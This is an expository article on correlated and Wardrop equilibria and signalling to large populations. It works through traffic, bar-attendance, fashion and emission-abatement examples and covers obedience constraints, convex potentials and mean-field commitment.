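# Public signals, correlated equilibria and information design for large learning populations

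## What it means to send signals to a large population

In game theory and economics, a signal is a message that reaches people before they decide what to do. A sender who reaches a very large number of recipients, each too small to matter alone, can shift what the whole group does without commanding anyone. A navigation service does this when it guides commuters, and a health authority does it when it publishes infection figures. Recipients have their own aims and may ignore the message. The theory concerns which patterns of behaviour a sender can bring about when recipients follow a message only if doing so serves their own aims. It draws on research into correlated equilibrium, information disclosure, games with infinitely many players, and learning.

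### One intersection

In *Correlated Equilibria*, a University of Bonn lecture, Kesselheim (2020) considers two drivers who reach a crossing at the same moment. A driver loses 1 by stopping, nothing by crossing if the other driver stops, and 100 if both cross and crash.

Without a traffic light, the game has three Nash equilibria, combinations of choices where neither driver gains by switching alone. In two of them, one driver always crosses and the other always waits. In the third, each driver crosses with probability 1/100, independently of the other, because at that probability crossing and stopping have the same expected loss (100 × 1/100 = 1). Both drivers then wait in about 98 percent of meetings and crash in 1 in 10,000, and each loses 1 on average.

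A traffic light can coordinate the drivers by showing green to one road and red to the other, with each road getting green half the time. A driver who sees red knows that the other sees green and will cross, so crossing would cost 100 and stopping costs 1. A driver who sees green knows that the other will stop, so crossing costs 0. Each does best to follow the light as long as the other does, and the average cost falls to 1/2 each. No police officer is needed to enforce this, because drivers who obey the light are making their best response, as Roth (2025) points out in *Correlated Equilibria*, slides for a course at the University of Pennsylvania. The drivers could not get the same result by tossing separate coins, because two people who each sometimes cross, independently, will sometimes cross together.

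The light is a correlation device, a known random rule that sends each player a recommendation. An obedience constraint requires that a player who hears a recommendation does at least as well by following it as by doing anything else, if the others follow theirs. A device that satisfies every obedience constraint is a correlated equilibrium.

The idea goes back to Aumann (1974), in *Subjectivity and correlation in randomized strategies*, where it was something of a by-product. According to Forges and Ray (2024), in *‘Subjectivity and correlation in randomized strategies’*, Aumann mainly wanted to know what happens when players base their choices on events whose probabilities they may disagree about, such as horse races and elections. They credit Rosenthal with first using the name "correlated equilibrium", also in 1974. The version with recommendations became prominent with Aumann (1987),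 in *Correlated Equilibrium as an Expression of Bayesian Rationality*. In this version, an outcome is drawn at random, each player receives a suggested action, and nobody gains by deviating while the others obey. Both definitions allow the same outcomes, so an analyst loses nothing by assuming that the sender just names an action.

A driver at a traffic light can infer the other driver's signal, since red for one implies green for the other. Aumann's example of the game of chicken shows what a device can achieve by hiding each player's signal from the other. Two players can each yield or insist. If both yield, each gets a payoff of 6 (higher is better). If only one insists, that player gets 7 and the other gets 2, and if both insist, both get 0. In the Nash equilibrium where both randomise, each expects 4⅔. Now suppose a device picks with equal chance among "both yield", "only the first yields"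 and "only the second yields", and shows each player only that player's own part. A player who hears "yield" thinks it equally likely that the other heard "yield" or "insist", so yielding earns (6 + 2)/2 = 4 on average, against (7 + 0)/2 = 3.5 for insisting. A player who hears "insist" knows that the other will yield, so insisting earns 7 rather than 6. Both players therefore obey, and each averages 5. No Nash equilibrium, or lottery over Nash equilibria, gives both players that much. If the device announced the draw publicly, the players would no longer always obey, because on "both yield" each would know that the other was about to yield and would insist.

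### From two drivers to a population

Suppose that 100,000 commuters choose between a bridge and a tunnel. If a share y_B takes the bridge and a share y_T the tunnel, the bridge trip lasts 10 + 40y_B minutes and the tunnel trip 20 + 20y_T. The list of shares (y_B, y_T) is called the flow. Koessler, Scarsini and Tomala (2023), in *Convergence and Correlation in Large Games*, define a class of games with a finite set of actions, where the cost of each action depends only on the flow and, possibly, on some unknown state of the world. Costs do not depend on which individuals choose each action, but the population may contain several groups with different actions and costs, such as lorries and cars.

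A Wardrop equilibrium is a flow at which nobody could lower their cost by switching action. In symbols, if y_a > 0 then c_a(y) ≤ c_b(y) for every other action b, where c_a(y) is the cost of action a at flow y. It is named after Wardrop, for his 1952 study of road traffic. For the commuters, equilibrium requires 10 + 40y_B = 20 + 20(1 − y_B), so half of them take the bridge and every trip lasts 30 minutes.

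One commuter who switches changes the share on the bridge by 1/100,000 and the bridge trip by about a fortieth of a second. More generally, a player of weight w who switches actions shifts the flow by w, and since costs are continuous in the flow, the effect on costs vanishes as w tends to zero. Koessler and colleagues use this step to prove that correlated equilibria of games with many small players converge to those of the idealised game, in which an agent takes the flow as given. Muller, Elie and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Correlated Equilibria in Mean-Field Games*, show how fast the approximation improves with population size in mean-field games, where each agent also has a state (a position, a stock of savings) that may change over time. Under suitable conditions, if N agents use a device built for an infinite population, none of them can gain more than an amount of order 1/√N by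 deviating.

People's reasons for following a signal change when each of them is a small part of the population. A driver who runs the red light at the intersection causes a crash, but a commuter who ignores advice changes only her own trip. She needs the message only as a clue to where everyone else is going.

That clue can work against the sender. Suppose a phone service tosses a coin each morning, directs 80 percent of commuters to the bridge on heads and 20 percent on tails, and shows each commuter only her own route. By Muller and colleagues' formula, once an agent has heard her advice, the probability of a flow is proportional to its original probability times the share of agents who get that advice under it. So a commuter who hears "bridge" puts the chance of heads at 80 percent. She expects 68 percent of the traffic to use the bridge, which would make the bridge trip about 37 minutes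 and the tunnel trip about 26, so she takes the tunnel. The device fails its obedience constraint because, when crowding slows a road, advice to use that road is evidence that it is crowded.

### What a sender can supply

A sender can provide a common random signal, private recommendations, or information about an uncertain state. These work in different ways, but real services often combine them.

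A common random signal only gives everyone the same thing to react to, and carries no information about the world. Muller and colleagues illustrate this with their Suits game, in which people choose between two fashions, A and B, and want to dress like the majority. The game has three equilibria: everyone in A, everyone in B, and an even split. A coin flip that everyone sees can determine which fashion the population wears that day, and nobody has a reason to choose the other one.

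Private recommendations, as in the game of chicken, leave each agent unsure what the others have heard. If the phone service chose them by tossing a separate coin for each of the 100,000 commuters, the tosses would average out, and the share on the bridge would typically be within a fifth of a percentage point of one half. Koessler and colleagues prove more generally that independent recommendations leave the flow fixed once the state is known. To make the flow vary from day to day for reasons unrelated to the state, a sender must draw it centrally and then divide the recommendations to match.

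To send information about a state, the sender must know something that the agents do not. Suppose an accident on the bridge adds 15 minutes to every bridge trip, and accidents happen on one morning in five. A sender who watches the bridge can now tell people something that matters even to a commuter who doesn't care about coordinating with others.

Signals can be public or private, whatever their content. Every agent receives a public signal and knows that all the others receive it too, as with a sign over a motorway. A private signal goes to a single agent, like a route shown on a driver's own phone, although the sender may correlate it with the signals others receive.

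An agent's prior is her belief before the message, here a 20 percent chance of an accident, and her posterior is her belief after it. Suppose the motorway sign reads "delays" on every accident morning and also on a quarter of clear ones. It then reads "delays" on 40 percent of mornings, half of which have an accident, so a commuter who sees it raises her estimate of the chance of an accident from 20 percent to 50 percent.

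She can do that calculation only if she knows the rule behind the sign and trusts the operator to stick to it. A sender commits by fixing the rule in advance and following it whatever the state turns out to be. For example, an operator can publish the sign's settings and let the equipment run, rather than decide each morning what drivers ought to believe. Bayesian persuasion, the choice of a disclosure rule to influence what receivers do, assumes this kind of commitment. Agents can also commit, by agreeing to follow advice before they hear it, which leads to the looser notion of coarse correlated equilibrium.

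### Regret

Many agents, and most learning programs, repeat what has worked instead of computing posteriors. Their performance can be measured by regret, which is how much better an agent would have done in hindsight under a fixed alternative rule. A commuter whose trips averaged 33 minutes over a season when the tunnel averaged 31 has a regret of 2 minutes a trip against the rule "always take the tunnel". A no-regret learner is one whose average regret tends to zero over time.

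The rule may also depend on the advice, as in "whenever the phone recommends the bridge, take the tunnel". Roth shows that a pattern of play is a correlated equilibrium exactly when no player expects to gain from any such rule, so obedience is meaningful even for agents without a prior. Kesselheim warns that hindsight is a slightly strange standard, because the others might have reacted if the player had behaved differently. This worry mostly goes away in a large population, where one commuter's detour is too small for anybody to react to.

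### Leverage

A signal's leverage is how much it can change a population's behaviour or costs compared with the equilibria possible without it. A signal can have leverage over behaviour but none over costs, as the commuter example shows. With no news about accidents, 45 percent of commuters take the bridge every day and the average trip lasts 31 minutes. With a sign that always reports the truth, half take the bridge on clear mornings, when every trip lasts 30 minutes, and a quarter take it on accident mornings, when every trip lasts 35. The sign makes a quarter of all commuters switch roads when there is an accident, but the average trip over the year is still 0.8 × 30 + 0.2 × 35 = 31 minutes.

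The vaguer "delays" sign also gives an average trip of 31 minutes, as does every other public report in this example. If p is the posterior probability of an accident, the equilibrium trip lasts 30 + 5p minutes. This is linear in p, and posteriors average to the prior, so the average trip time is the same for every report. With nonlinear cost functions, a truthful report can raise or lower the average.

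Recommendations that reveal nothing about the state have even less effect here. Koessler and colleagues prove that when the state is known and each road slows down as it fills, a correlated equilibrium can only select among Wardrop equilibria, all of which have the same total travel time. Advice alone can improve outcomes in some other games, such as one in which people enjoy a bar only when it is moderately full.

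An estimate of leverage also means little without a stated baseline equilibrium. Each setting of the traffic light picks one of the two lopsided equilibria, both of which have a total cost of 1. Compared with either of these, the light only shares the waiting fairly and doesn't reduce the total cost. Compared with drivers crossing at random, it halves the total cost.

### What to write down first

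Five things have to be on paper before any analysis can start.

| What to write down | For the commuters |
|---|---|
| The actions | Bridge or tunnel |
| The cost of each action as a function of the flow, and of the state if there is one | 10 + 40y_B minutes, plus 15 after an accident; 20 + 20y_T minutes |
| What agents already know | Accidents happen on one morning in five; nobody can see the bridge before setting out |
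| The sender's objective | The shortest average trip, or the fewest cars on the bridge after an accident |
| The equilibria without a signal | 45 percent on the bridge, 31 minutes |

Whether a signal is worth sending depends on the sender's objective. The truthful sign helps an ambulance service that needs the bridge clear, but not a planner who cares about the average trip.

Agents' existing knowledge includes whether they share a prior. Aumann defends the assumption that they do, arguing that people with exactly the same information have no rational basis for assigning different probabilities. Without this assumption, almost any outcome is possible. For example, he constructs a zero-sum game in which two players with different priors both expect to win 3.

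Koessler and colleagues note that every game of the kind they study has at least one Wardrop equilibrium when the state is known. Many have several, and the list of equilibria without a signal should include all of them. In the Suits game, a sender who listed only the even split would credit the coin with outcomes that the population could have reached without it.

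## Working out what recommendations alone can achieve

A sender who knows no more about the world than the agents do can still give advice. In this setting, every agent knows how the cost of each action depends on the flow and is unsure only of what the others will do. The sender chooses only a probability distribution μ over flows. Each day the sender draws a flow y from μ and recommends actions to the agents in the proportions of y. How much this can achieve depends on which distributions produce recommendations that agents will follow, and on how the best of those distributions compares with the Wardrop equilibria.

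### The obedience inequality

An agent who hears "take action a" should weight each flow by y_a, the share of the population that gets the same advice under it, when she works out her expected cost. Koessler, Scarsini and Tomala (2021), in *Correlated Equilibria in Large Anonymous Bayesian Games*, which is *Convergence and Correlation in Large Games* under another title, turn this into an inequality that must hold for every pair of actions a and b:

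∫ y_a c_a(y) dμ(y) ≤ ∫ y_a c_b(y) dμ(y)

The overall chance of hearing "a" is ∫ y_a dμ(y). Dividing both sides of the inequality by this chance gives the expected cost of obeying on the left and of switching to b on the right. A distribution that satisfies every such inequality is a correlated Wardrop equilibrium. If the population has several groups, such as lorries and cars, the inequalities must hold within each group.

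When μ puts all its weight on a single flow, the inequality reduces to y_a c_a(y) ≤ y_a c_b(y), which is the definition of a Wardrop equilibrium. Any lottery over Wardrop equilibria also satisfies the inequality, because inequalities that hold for each flow also hold on average. These lotteries require no clever design by the sender, so they are the natural benchmark for more sophisticated devices.

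The phone service's coin sent either 80 or 20 percent of commuters to the bridge. For this coin, the advice "bridge" gives 18.6 on the left and 13.2 on the right. These are the earlier 37 and 26 minutes multiplied by ½, the chance of hearing that advice.

Finding the best device only requires solving a linear programme. Suppose the sender wants to minimise the average of some quantity f(y), such as the mean trip time or the number of cars on the bridge. The objective and the obedience inequalities are linear in the probabilities in μ, even if costs are curved functions of the flow. With two actions, a designer can list the 101 flows from 0 to 100 percent in one-point steps and use standard software to choose a probability for each, subject to two obedience constraints and the requirement that the probabilities sum to 1.

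With n actions in one population, some best device uses at most n² + 1 flows. Koessler and colleagues point out that a device affects the problem only through the averages of f(y) and of the products y_a c_b(y), one for each pair of actions, which makes n² + 1 numbers. By a version of Carathéodory's theorem, an average of points from a connected set in d dimensions is also an average of at most d of those points. Counting only the differences between obeying and switching lowers the bound to n(n − 1) + 1, or three flows when there are two actions. A sender can therefore publish the whole device as a short list of flows and probabilities, which agents need to know before they can judge whether to obey.

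### The El Farol bar

The game about a moderately full bar is the El Farol problem, which Arthur introduced in 1994. Koessler and colleagues use a version from Mitsche, Saad and Saia (2013). Staying home costs 1. If a share y of the population goes, going costs max(2 − 4y, 4y − 2). This cost is 2 when the bar is empty, 0 when half the population goes, and 2 when everyone goes.

There are three Wardrop equilibria. If nobody goes to the bar, a person who went alone would have a cost of 2, compared with 1 at home, so everyone stays home. If a quarter of the people go, the cost of going is 2 − 1 = 1, and if three quarters go, it is 3 − 2 = 1. Both equal the cost of staying home, so nobody gains by switching. The average cost is 1 in all three equilibria, because everyone has the same cost as those who stay home.

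A planner who could give orders would send half the population to the bar every night. Those at the bar would have a loss of 0 and those at home a loss of 1, for an average of ½. But this isn't an equilibrium, because the people at home would rather be at the bar.

Now let a sender keep everyone home with probability p and otherwise send a random half. Someone who hears "go" knows that the bar will be half full and that going is free, so she goes. Someone who hears "stay" can't tell which flow the sender drew. Everybody hears "stay" on an empty night and half the people hear it on a busy one, so the two flows get weights p and (1 − p)/2. Staying costs 1 either way, while going costs 2 on an empty night and 0 on a busy one. She obeys if

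p × 1 + ((1 − p)/2) × 1 ≤ p × 2 + ((1 − p)/2) × 0

which simplifies to (1 − p)/2 ≤ p, or p ≥ 1/3. The average cost of the device is p × 1 + (1 − p) × ½ = (1 + p)/2, so the sender wants p as small as possible and picks 1/3.

| Flow drawn | Probability | Share who hear "stay" | Cost of staying | Cost of going |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody goes | 1/3 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Half go | 2/3 | 1/2 | 1 | 0 |

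The average cost is now 2/3, a third less than in any Wardrop equilibrium. A person who hears "stay" thinks the bar is equally likely to be empty or half full, so she expects a cost of 1 if she goes and is just willing to stay home.

No other device does better. Write g(y) for the cost of going and C(y) = (1 − y) + y g(y) for the average cost at flow y. Let D(y) = (1 − y)(1 − g(y)), which measures how much the people who hear "stay" lose by obeying. They will obey only if D averages at most zero over the draws. The sum C(y) + D(y)/3 equals 2/3 + (8/3)y(1 − 2y) for y up to ½, and 2/3 + (4/3)(2y − 1)² for larger y. Both expressions are at least 2/3 on their ranges. Since D averages at most zero, C must average at least 2/3. The device therefore closes two thirds of the gap between the cost in equilibrium (1) and under command (½), which is the most that recommendations alone can achieve.

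It is reasonable for people to obey on busy nights because some nights are empty. If the sender dropped the empty nights without telling anyone, the average cost would fall to ½ while people still believed the published odds. Once they noticed, they would know that "stay" meant a half-full bar, and nobody would obey it. The calculation therefore assumes that the sender keeps to p = 1/3, even though each empty night looks like a waste.

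The central draw matters too. Under the device, each person goes on a third of all nights. If everyone instead decided independently each night, going with probability 1/3, a third of the population would be at the bar every night. The cost of going would then be 2 − 4/3 = 2/3, and the people at home would want to go too.

It makes no difference here whether people commit to the device before hearing their advice. Muller and colleagues prove that correlated and coarse correlated equilibria coincide when there are only two actions and agents have no changing state. Someone who plans always to go departs from the advice only on nights when she hears "stay", so she gains from her plan exactly when she would gain from ignoring "stay".

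### What changes when everyone hears the draw

Suppose the sender publicly announces each night's flow before giving the private advice. On an empty night nothing changes, since nobody wants to sit in the bar alone. On a busy night, people who hear "stay" now know that half the population is going and that there would be no penalty for going, so they go too, and the device fails on two nights out of three.

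The same argument applies to any public signal when the state of the world is known. After the announcement, all agents have the same information about what the others will do, and the message has no effect on costs. In the resulting flow, no agent can lower their cost by switching, so it is a Wardrop equilibrium. A public signal can move the population between equilibria from day to day, but not to any other flow. Average cost under a public signal therefore lies between the costs of the best and the worst equilibrium, and in the bar game it is always 1.

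Muller and colleagues call a device homogeneous if it gives the whole population the same recommendation, which may be a randomised one such as "go with probability ½". They prove that, in mean-field games, a homogeneous device is a correlated equilibrium if and only if it recommends only Nash equilibria. Agents who hear a homogeneous recommendation know what everyone else is doing. If a message sent with positive probability does not describe a Nash equilibrium, an agent can therefore gain by playing her best response after that message and obeying all the others. If every message describes a Nash equilibrium, no agent can gain by disobeying.

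They also consider obedience that holds only approximately. If no agent can gain more than ε on average by deviating, a recommendation made with probability q is a Nash equilibrium to within ε/q, so rarer recommendations can be further from equilibrium. For example, if commuters accept an average loss of 0.1 minutes a day, they can lose at most 0.2 minutes each time they follow an announcement made on half of all mornings, but up to 10 minutes if it is made every hundredth morning.

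Two of their examples show when a public signal can still change the outcome. In the Suits game, a public coin can switch the whole population between fashions A and B. If the payoff from a fashion is the share of people wearing it, each person gets 1 when everyone dresses alike and ½ when the population is evenly split. The coin therefore doubles the payoff of people who were stuck at the even split.

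The Hipster game reverses the incentives, so each person wants to wear what others don't. Suppose the loss from wearing a fashion equals the share of people wearing it. If everyone were expected to follow an announcement to wear A, each person would do better by wearing B. The only equilibrium is an even split, so people will ignore every public announcement.

Private advice widens the range of possible outcomes in the Suits game, but it doesn't help the people who receive it. Suppose a tailor wants to sell both fashions every day and tosses a coin each morning. On heads, the tailor privately recommends A to 90 percent of people and B to the rest; on tails, the tailor does the reverse. Someone who hears "A" believes with probability 0.9 that A is the majority fashion. She therefore expects 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82 percent of people to wear A, and follows the advice. If the tailor announced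 the coin toss, the 10 percent who were told to wear the minority fashion would switch. Private advice thus produces a pattern that is not a mixture of equilibria, but the average payoff is 0.82, compared with 1 when everybody dresses alike.

In the Hipster game, even private advice can't change the outcome. If y is the share wearing A, a person who hears "A" obeys only if the average of y(2y − 1) is at most zero, and a person who hears "B" obeys only if the average of (1 − y)(1 − 2y) is at most zero. The two expressions add up to (2y − 1)², so if people obey both recommendations, the average of this square is also at most zero. A square is never negative, so this one must always be zero, which means the population splits evenly every day.

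### Games with a convex potential

The Hipster calculation is a small case of a general theorem. It concerns games with a potential, a single function Φ of the flow whose slope in the direction of each action is that action's cost:

∂Φ(y)/∂y_a = c_a(y)

Every congestion game has a potential, which is found by integrating each road's travel time from zero load to its actual load and summing over roads. For the commuters, whose bridge trip lasts 10 + 40y_B minutes and tunnel trip 20 + 20y_T, this gives Φ = 10y_B + 20y_B² + 20y_T + 10y_T². Since y_T = 1 − y_B, it simplifies to 30 − 30y_B + 30y_B², which is smallest at y_B = ½, the Wardrop equilibrium. The potential is convex if no road speeds up as it fills.

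Koessler and colleagues prove that in a game with a convex potential, every correlated or coarse correlated Wardrop equilibrium is a lottery over ordinary Wardrop equilibria, which all have the same costs.

1. With a convex potential, the Wardrop equilibria are exactly the flows that minimise Φ. Moving a few agents from a dear action to a cheaper one lowers Φ, so at a minimum no such move is available. Convexity ensures that any flow where no such move is available is a global minimum. Koessler and colleagues take this step from Sandholm (2001).

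2. Take any device μ and let z be a flow that minimises Φ. A convex function lies above its tangents, so for every flow y that the sender might draw, Φ(z) ≥ Φ(y) + Σ_a (z_a − y_a)c_a(y). Averaging over the draws and rearranging gives

   average of Σ_a y_a c_a(y) − Σ_a z_a × (average of c_a(y)) ≥ average of Φ(y) − Φ(z)

The first term on the left is the average cost of obeying. The second is the average cost to an agent who ignores the device and picks each action a with probability z_a. If the sender ever draws flows that don't minimise Φ, the right side is positive, so obeying costs more than choosing this way. At least one fixed action then costs less on average than obeying, so agents would refuse the device even before hearing their recommendations.

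3. The minimisers of Φ all have the same costs. Koessler and colleagues show this with Lagrange multipliers. All minimisers share the same multipliers, and the multiplier for a population is the cost of every action that its members use.

The phone service's coin illustrates the second step. The potential is 25.2 at both of the coin's flows and 22.5 at the minimum, so the right side is 2.7. Obedient commuters average 35.4 minutes. A commuter who always takes the tunnel averages 30, because half the traffic uses the tunnel on average. She saves 5.4 minutes a day, more than the guaranteed 2.7, so she wouldn't sign up to the service.

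The theorem holds even though the equilibrium wastes time. The commuters' average trip is 40 − 50y_B + 60y_B² minutes, which is lowest when five twelfths take the bridge, at about 29.6 minutes instead of the equilibrium's 30. No system of recommendations can achieve that saving. Koessler and colleagues prove the result for the flows themselves, not just for total cost, so an ambulance service that only wants the bridge empty can do no better than the planner. A sender can influence behaviour only when there is more than one equilibrium flow. For example, if two motorway lanes take the same time however full they are, people will follow any advice about which to use, but the advice doesn't change anyone's travel time.

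With one population and two actions, a designer can check the condition by eye. Such a game always has a potential, and it is convex if the cost of the second action minus the cost of the first never falls as more people choose the second. In the bar game, the cost of going falls until half the population is there. The potential is 1 + y − 2y² up to y = ½ and 2 − 3y + 2y² beyond, which is not convex because it has a hump at y = ¼. Private advice can make a difference in this game because people prefer company up to a point, but not on a road, where other users only add to the cost.

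Koessler and colleagues describe two forerunners of the theorem. Neyman proved in 1997 that with finitely many players, a convex potential and actions that vary continuously, every correlated equilibrium is a mixture of Nash equilibria. His result doesn't extend to coarse correlated equilibrium. Moulin, Ray and Sen Gupta (2014) give a game that meets his conditions and has only one correlated equilibrium, but also has a more efficient coarse correlated equilibrium. Advance commitment can therefore help a few large players even where it wouldn't help a large population of tiny ones. Díaz, Mitsche, Rustagi and Saia (2009) studied infinitely many small drivers on parallel roads and found that no correlated equilibrium has a lower total cost than the best Wardrop equilibrium. The newer theorem covers whole networks and every objective.

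The convex-potential theorem allows drivers to have different origins and destinations, but if lorries and cars also have different cost functions, the game may have no convex potential. Muller and colleagues have a weaker result that needs no potential, but it requires payoffs that are linear in the population's distribution and a monotone game, which roughly means that an option's payoff falls as more people choose it. In a one-shot game of this kind, the average flow under any coarse correlated equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium, although the flow may still vary around that average from day to day. The convex-potential theorem also fails when agents are uncertain about the state of the world. It does extend to populations that learn without regret, whose average costs approach the Wardrop cost.

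### From an infinite population to a real one

All of these results treat the population as infinite. Koessler and colleagues justify this with limit theorems that run in both directions.

In a finite game, each player has a weight, and her obedience constraint compares her cost when she follows a recommendation with her cost after moving her own weight to another action. Multiplying each player's constraint for recommendation "a" by her weight and summing over players gives the obedience inequality for an infinite population, because the weights of the players who receive that recommendation sum to y_a. The only difference is the effect of each deviator's own weight, which vanishes in the limit. Any limit of correlated equilibria of the finite games is therefore a correlated Wardrop equilibrium. If the recommendations are independent, the variance of the flow also vanishes, and the limit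 is an ordinary Wardrop equilibrium.

Conversely, a sender can take a device designed for an infinite population and use it on n people. The sender draws a flow, rounds each share to a multiple of 1/n, and chooses at random who gets which advice. Koessler and colleagues show that nobody can then gain more than ε by disobeying, where ε tends to zero as n grows.

In the bar game, the approximation happens to be exact for any even number of people. With 100 people, someone who hears "stay" but goes anyway raises the share at the bar to 1 percent on an empty night, so her cost is 1.96 instead of 2. On a busy night she raises it to 51 percent, so her cost is 0.04 instead of 0. The two changes cancel, so going still costs her 1 on average, the same as staying home.

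Similar results exist for mean-field games. Campi and Fischer (2022), in *Correlated Equilibria and Mean Field Games*, define a device that draws one agent's strategy together with the path of the whole population, and require the two to be consistent. Muller and colleagues report that Campi and Fischer prove that N-player correlated equilibria converge to mean-field ones under suitable conditions. Muller and colleagues drop the consistency requirement by letting the sender draw the population's mix of strategies directly, and show that the two definitions are equivalent.

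The theorem for convex potentials therefore has a counterpart for large finite games. As every player's weight tends to zero, correlated equilibria approach lotteries over Wardrop equilibria, and the benefit of a mediator disappears. This is consistent with Ashlagi, Monderer and Tennenholtz (2008), who find that in congestion games, even with many players, the ratio of the highest welfare in a correlated equilibrium to the highest in a mixed-strategy Nash equilibrium can be arbitrarily large. Koessler and colleagues explain that some players in those examples keep a substantial weight however many others join. The number of players matters less than the size of the biggest one, so the limit result doesn't cover a city with a million private drivers and a delivery company that controls a fifth of the traffic. A mediator might still do some good there.

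Continuity matters as much as size. Muller and colleagues illustrate this with a population version of rock, paper, scissors in which payoffs jump. If everyone plays the same action, a single player gets 1 for beating it, 0 for matching it and −1 for losing to it. If the population plays two or more actions, the payoff is 1 for rock, −1 for paper and −3 for scissors. No Nash equilibrium exists, because everyone in a mixed population would switch to rock, and everyone in a uniform population would switch to whatever beats the common action.

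A device can nevertheless keep this population steady. On half of days it recommends paper to everyone, and on the other half it recommends paper to half the people and rock to the rest. A player who hears "rock" knows that the population is mixed and that rock pays best. A player who hears "paper" believes there is a 2/3 chance that everyone else heard it too. All three actions then give her an expected payoff of −1/3 (2/3 − 1 for scissors and −2/3 + 1/3 for rock), so she has no reason to disobey.

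Jumps in payoffs can also leave the sender with no recommendations that agents will obey exactly. In another of their games, people choose A or B, the less popular choice pays 1 and the other pays 0, and B pays 1 in a tie. Exactly one action wins each day, so at least one of "always A" and "always B" pays ½ or more on average. Obedient players average at most ½, since at most half of them can win, and they reach ½ only if the population ties every day. But then B always wins and everyone prefers it, so no correlated or coarse correlated equilibrium exists. A sender can still get arbitrarily close to one. For example, if the split alternates at random between 51 to 49 and 49 to 51, a player who hears "A" wins with probability 0.49 by obeying and 0.51 by switching.

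## Using advance commitment in games that unfold over time

A sender who offers recommendations also chooses when agents decide whether to follow them. Agents can decide after hearing the recommendations, or they can commit beforehand, knowing only the published odds, and let the sender act as a mediator who decides for them. Muller and colleagues describe the second arrangement as delegation, in which an agent either lets the mediator make all her decisions or acts alone without knowing what the population is about to do.

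An early decision weakens the constraint on the sender. The obedience inequality has to hold for every pair of a recommended action a and an alternative b. Adding up the inequalities for one alternative b over all the recommendations, and using the fact that the shares sum to 1, gives

∫ Σ_a y_a c_a(y) dμ(y) ≤ ∫ c_b(y) dμ(y)

The left side is the average cost of committing, and the right side is the average cost of always taking b. A device that satisfies this inequality for every b is a coarse correlated equilibrium. With n actions there are n conditions instead of n(n − 1), and a gain on one recommendation can offset a loss on another.

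Muller and colleagues use a three-action game to show how much advance commitment allows. Action A pays the share of people who choose A or C, B pays the share who choose B, and C always pays 0.05 less than A. Without commitment, nobody told to play C would do so, because A is better whatever the others do. Now suppose a mediator sends everyone to C on 20 days out of 21 and to B on the remaining day. An agent who commits to following the mediator gets 0.95 on C days and 1 on the B day, an average of 20/21. Someone who always plays A gets 1 on C days and nothing on the B day, which is the same average. An agent therefore has no reason to refuse the deal, even though it usually gives her an action she knows to be inferior. Commitment lets a mediator achieve more outcomes, both good and bad. This one is worse than everyone playing A, which would pay each agent 1 every day.

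### Recommending a whole policy

When a game unfolds over time, an agent's action today can change her state and so her options tomorrow. A policy is a rule that assigns an action to each state. If the rule may also depend on the day, then with three cities, two days and two choices there are already 2⁶ = 64 policies without randomisation.

Muller and colleagues treat each such policy as if it were a single action. The mediator draws a list y of shares, where y_π is the share of agents who get policy π, and tells each agent only her own policy. Let m(y) be the path that the population's distribution of states follows when everybody complies, and let J(π, m) be the expected payoff (higher is better) from using π while the population follows path m. The device μ is a mean-field correlated equilibrium if, for every rule u that replaces each policy π with some policy u(π),

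∫ Σ_π y_π J(u(π), m(y)) dμ(y) ≤ ∫ Σ_π y_π J(π, m(y)) dμ(y)

It is a mean-field coarse correlated equilibrium if this holds for every rule u that always returns the same policy. With 64 policies, the first definition amounts to 4,032 pairwise constraints and the second to 64. The definitions coincide when there are two actions and no changing state. But choosing between two actions on each of several days gives many possible policies, and then the timing of the decision matters.

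In the equivalent definition by Campi and Fischer, which Bonesini, Campi and Fischer also use, the mediator draws an agent's policy together with the population's path and shows her only the policy. Muller and colleagues' device produces such a pair if the mediator draws y, picks π with probability y_π and takes the path m(y). Conversely, the conditional probability of each policy given a path is that policy's share, and the consistency requirement guarantees that a population with those shares produces the path. An agent who hears a given policy has the same beliefs about the path under both definitions, so she would profit from the same deviations.

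### Drawing a random flow in continuous time

Campi, Cannerozzi and Fischer (2024), in *Coarse correlated equilibria for continuous time mean field games*, extend coarse correlated equilibrium to games in which agents act at every moment. Each agent's state drifts at a rate that depends on her action and on the population, and is also subject to private noise.

1. Before play starts, the mediator draws a path m for the population's distribution of states, together with a strategy for the agent. The draw is independent of her starting state and her noise. The strategy tells her how to act at each moment, given her starting state and the noise so far.

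2. The agent knows the probabilities behind the draw but not its outcome, and she commits or opts out. If she opts out, she picks a strategy that can respond only to her own starting state and noise. The path still affects her costs, but she can't react to it.

3. Optimality requires that committing costs her no more, in expectation, than any strategy she could choose outside.

4. Consistency requires that m_t is the distribution of X_t given m, at every time t, where X_t is the state of an agent who complies.

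In an infinite population the private noise averages out, so the distribution of states is no longer random once the mediator has drawn a path. Consistency therefore requires the share of agents in any region to equal the probability that a single complying agent is there, given the draw. Without this condition, the mediator could announce a path on which the average state rises by 1 and hand out strategies that raise it by only 0.8, so agents would judge the offer against a path that never happens. The condition refers to the whole path, including its future, because the mediator draws all of it before the start.

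The random path resembles a common shock, such as weather, except that the mediator designs it instead of it coming from outside the game, and only agents who commit can respond to it. Campi and colleagues prove that such a solution exists under an additional convexity assumption.

### An emission-abatement game

The existence proof doesn't say how to build a useful device. Campi, Cannerozzi and Cartellier (2023), in *Coarse correlated equilibria in linear quadratic mean field games*, compute some for a game in which countries cut their emissions. They offer it as a toy example and make no claim that it is the right economic model of climate agreements. Let X_t be one country's cumulative abatement, α_t its current rate of abatement and m_t the average of X_t over all countries. A country's expected payoff up to time T is

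E ∫ [a m_t − (b/2)m_t² − ½α_t² − (ε/2)(m_t − X_t)²] dt, where dX_t = α_t dt + dW_t

The first two terms are the benefit from everyone's abatement, which tails off as the average rises. The third is the country's own cost. The last is a reputational cost for being far from the average in either direction.

A small country can't change average abatement, so the shared benefit doesn't affect what it does. In the only Nash equilibrium, average abatement stays at its starting level m₀, and countries just correct their own drift away from the average. A planner who could give orders would have them abate. Campi and colleagues prove that no coarse correlated equilibrium reaches the planner's payoff unless the planner's solution is a Nash equilibrium. They also prove that any coarse correlated equilibrium with a non-random path is the Nash equilibrium, so a mediator has to randomise to improve on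 it.

The simplest way is to draw a single number Z and aim for the straight path m_t = m₀ + tZ. A committed country abates at rate Z, plus a correction φ_t(m_t − X_t) that pulls it back towards the path. The corrections average to zero across countries, so the path is consistent.

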